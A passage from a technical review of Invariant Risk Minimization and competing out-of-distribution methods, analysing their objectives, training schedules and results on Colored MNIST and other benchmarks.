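In a second experiment, Choe and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the digit's relationship to the label is exactly invariant. They kept the original colour probabilities and varied how much the label noise rate differed between the training environments, with the average fixed at 25%. IRMv1's test accuracy was 66.2% with equal noise rates and 70.4% when the rates differed by 0.05, so a small violation did no harm. Accuracy was close to 50% when they differed by 0.1, the same as the difference for colour, and fell towards ERM's level with larger differences. IRMv1 thus gives more weight to whichever cue varies less between environments. On real data, it may favour a misleading feature if the one we want is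 measured or labelled less consistently across sites.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues find in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can fall dramatically when the spurious features are strongly correlated with the label. This may be partly because strong correlations leave little room for the environments to differ. If colour predicts the label correctly 98% of the time in one environment and 99% in the other, the two-bit calculation gives a penalty of about 0.0002 for the best colour-only rule. The digit rule then has the lower objective only if λ exceeds about 3,700, compared with 24.5 for the original probabilities.

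Smaller differences also require more data. Zhou and colleagues measure the separation Δ between environments as the largest difference in the average value of any spurious feature, given the invariant ones. In their linear model, if the environments differ enough in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\Delta^2}$$

Doubling the separation therefore reduces the data requirement as much as quadrupling the number of environments does. With no separation, no amount of data is enough. The only direct evidence on sample size for IRMv1 in the original task comes from *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, which cut the training data from 25,000 images per environment to 12,500 and then 6,250. IRMv1 behaved more like ERM as the data shrank.

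Zhou and colleagues also simulated data with 20 features, four of them invariant, usually in four environments. Each method selected four features, and they measured the share that were truly invariant. Increasing the separation from 0.1 to 0.6 raised this share from 20%, which is what random selection would give, to 100%. In a separate comparison, ten times as much data raised it from 70% to 100%. Their sufficient condition would require 17 environments, far more than four. The task was easier than the general one, because each feature was either wholly invariant or wholly spurious and a method could check them one at a time.

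Their experiments on Colored MNIST are less informative about IRM. They varied the difference in colour-flip probability between training environments and averaged over five runs:

| Difference | Training images | ERM, OOD accuracy | IRM, OOD accuracy | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 82.0% | 83.5% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 88.5% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
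| 0.8 | 2,000 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% |

IRM's accuracy on the worst group rises by 23 points, but ERM's rises by 22, although ERM makes no use of the environments. A likely reason is that colour becomes a weaker cue overall. With two equal-sized environments whose flip probabilities differ by 0.8, colour matches the label in only 40% to 60% of the pooled images. IRM leads ERM by 7 points even when the flip probabilities are the same, so some of the benefit probably comes from an effect of the penalty that doesn't depend on variation between environments. The accuracies are also well above 75%, so the labels cannot have had the usual 25% noise. Choe and colleagues hold colour's average reliability fixed, so their design gives better evidence that IRMv1 benefits from differences between environments.

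Even well-chosen environments may not make the invariant features easy to find. Zhou and colleagues assume that a certain problem of finding a few relevant variables among many is hard for every efficient algorithm. Under that assumption, they prove that there are datasets from which exhaustive search can recover the invariant direction but no efficient algorithm can with a similar amount of data. Two environments are enough to construct such a dataset, and the separation between them need not be small. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show how common such datasets are. In their simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

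## Training deep networks under the penalty

With the probabilities used in Colored MNIST and a large enough λ, the IRMv1 objective favours a rule very close to the digit rule. The fifth premise in the argument for IRM also requires that gradient descent can get a deep network to learn that rule. Training can fail at the start, when the network's outputs barely depend on the image and a heavy penalty tends to keep them that way. It can also fail later, once the network has memorised its training examples, because the penalty is then almost zero even if the network relies on colour.

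### Why the penalty starts late

The usual remedy for the first problem is to start with ordinary or nearly ordinary training and add the heavy penalty later. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the schedule that later methods inherited from the original experiments as 500 epochs (passes through the training data), with 190 epochs of warm-up and a penalty weight of 1,000,000. Each update uses all 50,000 training images, so the warm-up lasts only 190 updates.

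*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a public reimplementation, reports that if the penalty outweighs the training loss, the network converges to the same output for every image and never recovers, leaving accuracy at 50% in every environment. If the penalty is too weak, the network behaves as under ERM, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% at test. The reimplementation raises λ gradually from zero, whereas the original code jumps to a high value after the warm-up. It reached more than 70% in training and more than 60% at test, but the result still varied with the random seed. It stopped training when accuracy looked acceptable in all the environments, including the test one, because it found no principled way to choose a stopping point from the training environments alone.

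The two-bit model shows why a heavy penalty at the start causes collapse. Take the predictor t × digit, which outputs zero for every image at t = 0 and is the digit rule at t = 0.5. With squared loss, the IRMv1 objective is

$$t^2 - t + 1 + 2\lambda\, t^2 (t - 0.5)^2$$

The penalty is zero at t = 0 and t = 0.5 and positive in between. At λ = 1,000, the objective rises from 1 at t = 0 to 8.6 at t = 0.25, then falls to 0.75 at t = 0.5. Some paths that also change the weight on colour have a much smaller rise, but none avoids it, because the objective has a local minimum very close to the zero predictor. Gradient descent that starts near this minimum therefore stays near it. Without the penalty, the objective falls all the way from t = 0 to t = 0.5, so a warm-up can move the network away from zero before the penalty creates this barrier.

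### The length of the warm-up

A warm-up leads the network towards ERM's solution, and the penalty then has to move it from there to a solution that relies on the digit. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested the effect of warm-up length. They trained nine methods, including IRMv1, on Colored MNIST after 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs of ordinary training. For each length they tried five penalty weights and used test accuracy to choose the weight and the stopping point.

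Without pretraining, all nine methods failed at every penalty weight. Pretraining helped, but its length had no consistent relation to final accuracy, and too much of it could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Even at the best length, the methods fell short of the 72.1% accuracy of a network trained without colour. These results are optimistic, because choosing the weight and stopping point this way requires labelled test data.

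In a second experiment, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou started from a correct solution, a network trained on images without colour, and continued training it on the coloured images with six of the methods, each at its largest penalty weight. Test accuracy gradually fell as the networks began to use colour. They suggest that some wrong solutions may also satisfy the penalties, or that the penalties may be too weak to keep the network at the correct solution. For IRMv1, the exact two-bit analysis gives little support to the first explanation, because at these probabilities only the digit rule and the zero predictor have zero penalty. But a real network can also lower its penalty by memorising examples, which the two-bit model cannot represent.

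Their remedy is to give the network both features before the penalty is applied. The method, also called Bonsai, has four steps on Colored MNIST:

1. Train a network on the pooled data in the ordinary way, stopping before it overfits.
2. Divide the training images into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network to minimise whichever of the two groups' average losses is larger.
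4. Train a third network to reproduce the predictions of both, using one shared representation and a separate linear classifier for each.

If the first network relies only on colour, colour predicts the label correctly for every image in one group and incorrectly for every image in the other. The digit predicts it correctly for 75% of the images in both groups, so the second network does better by using the digit. The shared representation then has to contain both colour and digit. IRMv1 or another method starts from this representation and can either keep adjusting it or freeze it and train only the final classifier.

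| Starting point | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 27.3% | 54.0% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary pretraining, best length | 27.3% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Rich features | 43.4% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| Rich features, frozen | 35.6% | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Freezing the representation improves IRMv1 by only one point over the best warm-up, though the comparison favours the warm-up because its length was chosen with test data. The main benefit of freezing is that it removes the need to find that length. The penalty is still necessary, since ERM scored only 35.6% on the same frozen features.

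On real images, the features seem to matter more than the penalty. Camelyon17 tests tumour detection in tissue images from hospitals not used in training. With settings chosen on data from the training hospitals, frozen rich features raised ERM's accuracy from 66.6% to 78.2% and IRMv1's from 68.6% to 78.0%, so IRMv1 had no advantage when both used the same features. A third round of feature discovery lowered both scores to about 73%, apparently because the extra features were less predictive.

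### Memorised examples and the vanishing penalty

A longer or more careful schedule does not help if the network can memorise its training set. Lin, Dong and colleagues, in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), prove that any model with zero loss on every training example solves both the two-level IRM objective and IRMv1. Losses cannot be negative, so no other classifier could do better in any environment, which satisfies IRM's constraint, and no other model could have a lower total loss. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so the IRMv1 penalty is also zero for every λ. This holds whichever features the model uses. V-REx has the same problem, because the variance of the losses across environments is zero when every loss is zero.

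This result concerns the training sample rather than the underlying probabilities, so the problem does not arise in the two-bit model, which has no individual images to memorise.

Lin and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with ERM and computed the invariance penalties without applying them. They also measured the share of test images whose predicted class changed when they swapped the colour. The penalty rose as the network learned colour, then fell towards zero as it memorised the training images. Swapping the colour still changed 60–80% of predictions. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with less data. When they applied the penalties during training on 10,000 or 20,000 images, the penalties again fell to zero, and 20–40% of predictions still depended on colour.

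Test accuracy therefore depends heavily on the amount of data. The next table gives their scores, averaged over three runs, for networks of the original width (390 units per hidden layer). "No colour" is ERM trained on data without the spurious feature.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Bayesian IRM | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
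| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 32.6% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

With 5,000 images, IRMv1 scores only five points higher than ERM. The network trained without colour still scores 64.2%, so learning to read the digits from so few examples is not the main difficulty. ERM's score rises as the training set shrinks, which fits the earlier explanation that memorising the exceptions to the colour pattern teaches a network a little about shape.

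Ordinary ways of limiting overfitting recover only part of the lost accuracy. With 10,000 images and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), IRMv1 reached 95.2% accuracy in training but only 21.8% at test. The training accuracy is so far above the 85% ceiling for new images that the network must have memorised many labels. The usual weight decay gave 35.6% at test, and ten times as much gave 49.8%. Another tenfold increase left both training and test accuracy near 50%, the level of a constant prediction. Stopping early raised the best of these test scores to only 50.7%.

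### Bayesian and sparse versions

For a given representation, Bayesian IRM estimates a probability distribution over classifiers from the pooled data and another from each environment. Its penalty is how much better each environment's distribution predicts that environment's examples than the pooled distribution does. If the representation contains only invariant features, the distributions become the same as the amount of data grows, and the penalty goes to zero.

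In practice the classifier is a single number that multiplies the output, as in IRMv1. Its mean is fixed at 1 and its variance is a hyperparameter. One gradient step on an environment's data gives that environment's distribution, and both distributions use the same random draws so that most of the sampling error cancels. Lin and colleagues report 67.0% with shared draws and 63.9% without them when training on 20,000 images. A version that replaced the distributions with single classifiers scored 57.3%. Training took about 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 for the small networks used on Colored MNIST.

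With 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM had 66.7% accuracy in training and 66.4% at test. The close match suggests that the network neither memorised the labels nor relied much on colour. With all 50,000 images, however, the method beat IRMv1 by only 2.5 points, so it helps most when data are scarce relative to the network's size.

In 2022 Xiao Zhou and colleagues proposed sparse IRM, which addresses the same problem by encouraging the network to use fewer connections. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues reimplemented it because its code was not yet public. They averaged accuracy over 19 test environments, with colour's error rate β from 0.05 to 0.95, so their scores are not directly comparable with accuracy at the usual β = 0.9. Sparse IRM scored 67.7%, Bayesian IRM 67.9% and IRMv1 67.1%. Nearly all the methods they tested lost accuracy in networks wider than the original 390 units, and the sparse and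 Bayesian versions were among the three that held up best at widths of 800 or more.

### Other ways to solve the same problem

Ahuja and colleagues avoid the penalty by turning IRM into a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with their average. The algorithm updates each classifier in turn to lower the loss in its environment, and an equilibrium is a point where no such update can lower that loss. They prove that the predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors if sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Under that condition, changing one classifier can move the average to any allowed classifier. So if some allowed classifier had a lower loss than the average in one environment, changing that environment's classifier could move the average to it, and the original point would not be an equilibrium.

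The game needs no λ and permits nonlinear classifiers, so it avoids the gap between IRM and IRMv1. It can still overfit, because a model that fits every training example meets IRM's constraint and is therefore an equilibrium by the same theorem. In the tests by Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, the game averaged 65.7% over the 19 environments, slightly below IRMv1.

Pareto IRM keeps the penalties but changes how training balances them against the loss. Training with a fixed λ minimises a weighted sum of loss and penalty. On a plot of the best achievable loss against the penalty, a weighted sum can reach only the parts of the curve that bulge towards the origin, so no λ can reach a good compromise where the curve bends the other way. Chen and colleagues therefore start with ordinary training and then let an optimiser recompute the weights at every step. The optimiser targets a preset ratio between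 the objectives, with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties many orders of magnitude smaller than the loss. On the version of Colored MNIST where IRMv1 fails in theory, an extensive search over fixed weights and warm-up lengths did no better than this optimiser. The ratio must still be chosen, but Chen and colleagues found the results fairly insensitive to it.

The two-level solver of Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, called BLOC-IRM, combines the game with a gradient penalty. At each step it does the following:

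1. Starting from a shared classifier, take one gradient step for each environment on that environment's loss.
2. Average the results to get a new shared classifier.
3. Update the representation to lower the loss of the shared classifier plus a penalty on its gradient in each environment.

The third step accounts for how a change in the representation would have changed the classifiers. Unlike the game, the solver produces a single classifier, which the penalty pushes towards being optimal in every environment. Replacing this penalty with the V-REx penalty cut average accuracy from 69.5% to 62.7%.

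The table compares each change with IRMv1 in the same set of experiments. Frozen rich features are compared with the best warm-up.

| Change | IRMv1 | With the change | Test environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen rich features | 68.9% | 69.9% | β = 0.9 |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.5% | 70.0% | β = 0.9 |
| Pareto IRM (also adds V-REx) | 67.3% | 69.2% | β = 0.9 |
| Sparse IRM | 67.1% | 67.7% | Average of 19 |
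| IRM Games | 67.1% | 65.7% | Average of 19 |
| Smaller batches | 67.1% | 68.3% | Average of 19 |
| Two-level solver, smaller batches | 68.3% | 69.5% | Average of 19 |

No change adds more than 2.5 points on the standard amount of data, partly because networks that never see colour score about 72–73%, which leaves little room for improvement. Colored MNIST at its usual size is therefore a poor test for choosing between these algorithms. The differences between them are much clearer in the experiments with fewer images.

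The two-level solver also did better on the probabilities for which IRMv1 fails in theory. Its accuracy averaged 84.2% over the test environments, compared with 83.1% for ERM and 76.9% for IRMv1. IRMv1 is clearly worse than ERM here, as the exact analysis predicts for the loss, but Chen and colleagues found it better at β = 0.9. The different averages do not explain the reversal, since IRMv1's accuracy also varied twice as much as ERM's across the test environments. The ranking of the methods on this task evidently depends on the details of training.

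### Batch size and the choice of test environment

Most work on Colored MNIST used the whole training set for every update, as the original experiments did. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues argue that this removes the randomness that helps training escape poor solutions. When they used batches of about 1,000 images, the average score of seven IRM variants rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and the gap between the best and worst fell from 2.5 points to 1.1. Some of the reported differences between methods may therefore come from the training procedure.

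However, the small-batch and full-batch runs differed in more than batch size. The small-batch runs used settings tuned for them, while the full-batch runs kept the original settings. The small-batch runs also made nearly 10,000 updates (200 epochs at 1,024 images per batch), compared with 500 in the full-batch runs. The gain could come from any of these differences.

They also criticise the use of a single test environment. IRM Games ranked above IRMv1 at β = 0.9 but below it for β under 0.4. For a fixed predictor, expected accuracy is linear in β, so we can estimate accuracy at the two ends from the average and the gap between the best and worst environments. For IRM Games, an average of 65.7% and a gap of 8.8 points give about 62% at β = 0.1 and 70% at β = 0.9. A model that ignored colour would score the same at both. IRM Games does better when the colours are reversed, so it must rely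 slightly on colour in the opposite direction to the training data, which raises its score when β = 0.9 is the only test.

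## Objectives that hold something else constant across environments

IRM requires the average label for given features to be the same in every environment. Other methods also use environment labels but equalise the distribution of the features, the loss or the gradients. On the original Colored MNIST, the digit satisfies all of these conditions. If the mix of digits, the mix of labels or the label noise also changes between environments, the digit satisfies some of the conditions but not others.

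### The distribution of the features

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, adds a second network D that tries to identify an example's environment from its features. The representation is adjusted to make this as hard as possible while still predicting the label:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \; \max_{D} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) - \lambda \, L_{env}(D \circ \Phi)$$

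L_env is the loss of D. If the best possible D can only guess, the features have the same distribution in every environment. CORAL matches only the covariances of the features. For environments A and B with features Z_A and Z_B, its penalty is

$$\left\| \mathrm{Cov}(Z_A) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z_B) \right\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices.

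Both methods assume that the useful features are equally common in every environment. This is reasonable if two hospitals see the same mix of patients but one has a brighter scanner, but not if the mix changes. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a task where half the labels are positive in one environment and 90% are positive in another. A classifier that is accurate in the first environment predicts positive half the time, and matching the features forces it to do the same in the second. Its accuracy there is then at most 60%, because at most half the examples can be correct positives and a tenth correct negatives. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, which seems to be a slip.) Training on the first environment alone would have worked in both.

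Colored MNIST exposes a different weakness, which is that matching feature distributions does not rule out colour. If the classes are balanced, half the images are red in every environment, including the test environment, so colour has the same distribution everywhere. The digit does too, and only the combination changes, since digit and colour agree on 65% of images in one training environment and 70% in the other. A method that matches features can therefore satisfy its condition by dropping the digit and keeping colour, which gives a lower training loss than the digit does.

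The usual justification for feature matching is an upper bound on the error in a new environment. The bound is the sum of the error in the old environment, the distance between the two feature distributions, and the lowest total error that a single classifier on those features could achieve across both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues object that people often treat the last term as a constant, although it depends on the representation. For colour on Colored MNIST, the three terms are 15%, 0 and 95%. Someone who ignored the last term would expect a test error of 15%, but the actual error is 90%.

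The available scores are consistent with this analysis. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) reports results on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, averaged over its three test environments, with settings chosen on data from the test environment. Domain-adversarial training scored 57.0% and CORAL 58.6%, about the same as ERM's 57.8%, while IRM scored 67.7%.

*Unsupervised Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) extends invariance to unlabelled data by comparing something like the features' distribution across environments, since a method cannot compare the average label for given features without labels.

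### The distribution within each class

Conditional versions of feature matching require the features to have the same distribution among examples with the same label:

$$P(\Phi(X^e) \mid Y^e = y) = P(\Phi(X^{e'}) \mid Y^{e'} = y) \quad \text{for every } y$$

This condition rules out colour on Colored MNIST, because 80% of class 1 images are red in one training environment and 90% in the other. It allows the digit's shape, because 75% of class 1 images show a digit from 5 to 9 in both. This is why Arjovsky and colleagues remark that class-conditional matching could in principle solve the task as well as IRM does. However, the conditional version of domain-adversarial training scored only 59.5% in the DomainBed results above, so the condition is evidently harder to satisfy with a real network than the remark implies.

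Class-conditional matching suits problems where the label produces the features and only the proportions of the labels change, such as a disease that has the same symptoms everywhere but is more common in some places. It is a poor fit when the input determines the label. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a binary label that is a fixed function of a discrete input, with some random flips, and let only the frequencies of the inputs vary. The full input is then an invariant representation in IRM's sense, but they show that for almost every pair of input distributions, class-conditional matching rules out every representation that carries any information.

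### The loss

V-REx penalises the variance of the loss across environments. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, define it as

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e} R^e(f) + \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\right)$$

The method assumes that future shifts will be in the same direction as the differences between the training environments, but may be larger. The two-bit model satisfies this assumption exactly. For any fixed predictor, the loss is a linear function of β, the probability that colour disagrees with the label. The rule "0.7 × colour" has a loss of 0.185 at β = 0.1 and 0.325 at β = 0.2. Extending the line to the test environment, where β = 0.9, gives the rule's actual loss there, 1.305. A predictor with equal losses in the two training environments has the same loss for every β.

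We can also write the test environment as a weighted combination of the training ones, because 0.9 = 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1. Worst-case training, including Group DRO, allows only non-negative weights, so it does not cover the test environment. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, worst-case training reached 22.3% test accuracy, IRMv1 reached 66.9 ± 2.5%, and V-REx reached 68.7 ± 0.9%. For V-REx, they replaced the IRMv1 penalty and kept all the other settings, which the original search had selected partly by test accuracy.

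Requiring equal losses can also identify the causes of the label. Krueger and colleagues prove this for linear structural models in which every cause of the label is observed and the environments fix each input at three different values in turn. If a predictor does not use the causal weights, setting its losses equal gives a quadratic equation in the value at which an input is fixed. This equation has at most two solutions, so the losses cannot be equal at all three values. The number of environments needed again grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

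The proof assumes that the label is equally noisy for all inputs. V-REx treats a high loss caused by noise the same as one caused by a bad model, so if one environment is noisier, the method may make predictions worse in the others to equalise the losses. On the simulated regression tasks from the original IRM paper, V-REx did poorly when the label noise varied between environments, whereas IRM did well.

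V-REx handles changes in the mix of inputs better than IRMv1. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST whose training environments also differed in the share of digits 0–4, the digits representing each class, or the shade of each colour. V-REx beat IRMv1 on all three, but neither was reliable when the environments differed strongly. In a random search over 340 settings, IRMv1 never beat chance in the most unbalanced cases, while V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials.

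### The variance of the gradients

Fishr compares how individual examples would change the model. Let g_i^e be the gradient of the loss on example i in environment e, with one entry for each weight of the network. For each weight, Fishr computes the variance of these entries over the examples in an environment, which gives a vector v_e, and penalises differences between environments:

$$v_e = \mathrm{Var}_i\left(g_i^e\right), \qquad \text{penalty} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \left\| v_e - \bar{v} \right\|^2$$

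Here v̄ is the average of the v_e.

The argument for Fishr's penalty concerns the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If a small change in some weight barely affects the loss in environment A but raises it sharply in B, Ramé and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has combined separate strategies for the two environments. Matching the losses and their curvature across environments is meant to prevent this. Measuring a large network's curvature directly takes a lot of computation, but the gradient variance approximates it under some assumptions. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is not fully justified in theory, though on Colored MNIST the two quantities had a cosine similarity above 0.996. Training with Fishr also cut the squared difference between the environments' losses from 0.01 under ERM to about 0.000004, although the penalty does not include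 the losses themselves.

This is less surprising in simple cases, where Fishr nearly reduces to V-REx. In the two-bit model with half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the digit's weight is (f − Y) × digit. The digit is ±1, so the squared gradient is (f − Y)², and the gradient's variance is twice the loss when the average gradient is zero. Fishr therefore has the same difficulty with noise as V-REx. In the regression example where X₁ causes the label, the gradient variance for the correct rule of predicting X₁ is 100 in one environment and 400 in the other. A model can also satisfy Fishr by memorising the training set, because the gradients vanish along with the losses.

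Ramé and colleagues used the original network and IRM's settings, including the late increase in the penalty, and averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy, greyscale digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRMv1 | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, final classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
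| Fishr, representation only | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

The highest test score, 73.8%, probably overstates what that version learned. That score is eight points above the training accuracy, so the model, like IRM Games, must have relied slightly on colour in the opposite direction to the training data. Fishr on all weights shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Applying the penalty to the final classifier alone gives the most balanced result. It added only 2.7% to training time on one image dataset with a ResNet-50, a standard image network.

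### A high quantile of the loss

Preparing for the worst imaginable environment can be too cautious, and preparing for the average one may not be cautious enough. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose minimising a quantile of the loss over environments. For a level τ, such as 0.9, the aim is to find the model with the lowest value q that its loss stays below in a share τ of environments:

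$$\min_{f,\, q} \; q \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_e\left(R^e(f) \le q\right) \ge \tau$$

This needs a probability distribution over environments, with training and future environments both drawn from it. τ then has a concrete meaning. Suppose β is between 0.1 and 0.2 in 95% of environments and 0.9 in the rest. At τ = 0.9, "0.7 × colour" is better than the digit rule, because its loss is at most 0.325 in the 95% group, compared with 0.375 for the digit rule. At τ = 0.96, the environments with β = 0.9 count too, and the digit rule is far better. Colour is the right choice for someone who can tolerate failure in one environment in twenty, but it would be a serious mistake if reversals became common after training.

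Two training environments give almost no information about the upper end of such a distribution, so the method has to assume a shape for it. If we fit a normal distribution to the losses, the quantile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which makes the objective similar to V-REx. In the two-bit model, ERM's solution has losses of 0.167 and 0.269 in the two environments. The fitted quantile exceeds the digit rule's loss of 0.375 only when τ is above about 0.985, so even a τ of 0.9 or 0.95 would favour ERM's solution, which mostly follows colour.

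### Changing the digits, the labels or the noise

The original Colored MNIST cannot separate most of these conditions, but small changes to it can. Keep colour 80% reliable in the first training environment and 90% in the second, and make one of the following changes:

- **More high digits.** In the second environment, 80% of the images show a 5–9. The label still depends on the digit, with 25% flipped.
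- **More positive labels.** In the second environment, 80% of the labels are 1. The digit now depends on the label, as in the two-bit model, and matches it 75% of the time.
- **Different noise.** The flip rate is 20% in the first environment and 30% in the second.

The table shows whether the digit satisfies each condition. The entries for the loss and the gradient variance use the rule "0.5 × digit" and the gradient for the digit's weight.

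| Held constant | Original | More high digits | More positive labels | Different noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average label given the features (IRM) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Distribution of the features | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Distribution within each class | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Loss (V-REx) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient variance (Fishr) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

IRM and class-conditional matching give opposite answers in the two middle columns. With more high digits, the probability of label 1 given a digit from 5 to 9 stays at 75%, but the probability of a digit from 5 to 9 given label 1 rises from 75% to 92%. With more positive labels, the first probability rises to 92% and the second stays at 75%. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether the digit determines the label or the label determines the digit, which the original dataset gives no way to test.

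In the last column, only holding the distribution of the features constant still allows a model to use the digit, and it also allows the model to use colour. IRM worked despite varying noise in the regression example because that noise averaged zero and so did not change the average label. It fails here because flipping labels does change the average, from 80% to 70% for digits 5–9. Consistent with this, Choe and colleagues found that IRMv1's accuracy fell to about 50% when the noise rates differed by 0.1.

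V-REx's condition is easier to satisfy than IRM's, although V-REx appears to do best in the table. With two environments, equal loss is a single equation, and a predictor that uses colour can satisfy it by offsetting lower loss on some inputs with higher loss on others. In the case with more high digits, one such predictor outputs −0.93 for a green 0–4 and 0.5 for everything else, so it uses colour only for low digits. Its loss is about 0.332 in both training environments, and a slight adjustment makes the two losses exactly equal. The digit rule's loss is 0.375, so the adjusted predictor has a lower V-REx objective however large λ is. If colour reverses at test and the digits are balanced, its accuracy is 42.5%, compared with 75% for the digit rule. The predictor fails IRM's exact condition. Of the 15 ways to group the four inputs, only separating them by digit satisfies that condition.

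### When discarding unstable features is a mistake

The second premise in the argument for IRM is that the relation we want the model to learn is the same in every environment. Even when such a relation exists, others may also be worth using. On the Colored MNIST test set, predicting the label from colour, with the training correlation reversed, would be 15 percentage points more accurate than predicting it from the digit. Unlabelled test images can provide grounds for this reversal that the training data cannot.

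In the two-bit model, digit and colour are independent given the label, so the rate at which they agree depends only on their error rates:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2\alpha)(1 - 2\beta)$$

Predictions from the digit and from colour agree on 67.5% of the pooled training images but on only 30% of the test images. If the digit's error rate α is still 0.25, the test agreement rate implies that colour's error rate β is 0.9, and the model can reverse its use of colour. About a hundred unlabelled images would be enough to detect the reversal. Even if α has changed, an agreement rate below 50% shows that colour has reversed, provided the digit is still better than chance. The method needs the invariant feature as a reference for recalibrating the unstable one. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), by Cian Eastwood and others, develops this idea of using spurious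 features at test time.

The method fails if colour depends directly on the digit instead of on the label, because the rate at which colour and digit agree then gives no information about how colour relates to the label. This is the case in Slavutsky and Blei's version of Colored MNIST. The images have the same distribution in every environment and only the effect of colour on the label changes, so the change cannot be detected from unlabelled images.

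Slavutsky and Blei consider cases where the environment affects the label directly, which makes premise 2 false. For example, hospitals may use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia from the same X-ray. In general, no representation of the X-ray will then have the same relation to the diagnosis at every hospital. Slavutsky and Blei also change the goal from good worst-case performance to good average performance in new environments drawn from the same population as the training environments.

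Their method adds a number γ_e to the model for each environment, which shifts all of that environment's predictions up or down:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \gamma_e] = h\left(\theta^\top \Phi(x) + \gamma_e\right), \qquad \gamma_e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here θ is a vector of weights, and h converts a score into an average label. Training fits θ, Φ and σ together, averaging over the possible values of γ_e. The γ_e term can account for a hospital's unusually strict criteria, so the network does not have to fit their effect using features of the images. For a new hospital, γ_e is unknown, so the model averages over its distribution. With two classes and a symmetric h, this averaging never changes which class is more probable, so γ_e affects classification only through what the network learned in training.

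They express the cost of invariance in terms of information. I(a; b | c) measures how much b reduces uncertainty about a when c is already known. The information about the label that a representation loses is

$$I(y; x \mid \Phi) = I(y; e \mid \Phi) + I(y; x \mid e, \Phi) - I(y; e \mid x)$$

Invariance means making the first term on the right zero. This can raise the second term, which is the useful information left in the input once the environment and the features are known. The last term does not depend on the representation. On Colored MNIST, dropping colour makes the first term zero but the second term large. This is worthwhile if the correlation between colour and label may reverse, but not if new environments resemble the training ones.

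The experiments support the method less clearly than the theory does. On the paper's version of Colored MNIST, the random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment, whether or not colour affected the label. But accuracy cannot show the benefit of keeping colour in this task, because a model that recognises the digit and ignores colour already has the best possible accuracy. When colour affects the label, the probability of label 1 in the training environments is between 55% and 95% for even digits and between 5% and 45% for odd ones, depending on colour. The best guess in these and all the test environments is therefore 1 for even digits and 0 for odd ones. The differences between methods probably reflect how well each network learned to tell odd from even in a single pass through the data.

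They also predicted the activity of molecules in four laboratory tests, with groups of structurally similar molecules as environments. The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy on all four. On one, it scored 86.6%, compared with 65.3% for IRM and 64.9% for ERM. On that test and one other, its accuracy was the same in every run to three decimal places, as would be expected if it gave nearly every molecule the more common label. If so, always predicting the overall proportion of active molecules would have had a slightly lower log loss than the model's on the first test (0.39 against 0.43), so these two results are weak evidence that the model learned anything useful about the molecules. On the hospital images of Camelyon17, it again had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss, though all the methods compared used a small network with two convolutional layers.

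## Debiasing with group labels, or with no labels for the bias

IRM assumes that the training data come from environments where the spurious relation differs. Many datasets don't record where each example came from, or have environments where this relation barely differs. One alternative is to record the value of the spurious feature for every example, such as the colour of each digit. The label and the spurious feature together divide the data into groups. Colored MNIST has four groups, because each of its two classes appears in red and in green. Other methods use neither environments nor group labels, so they have to estimate which examples go against the spurious correlation.

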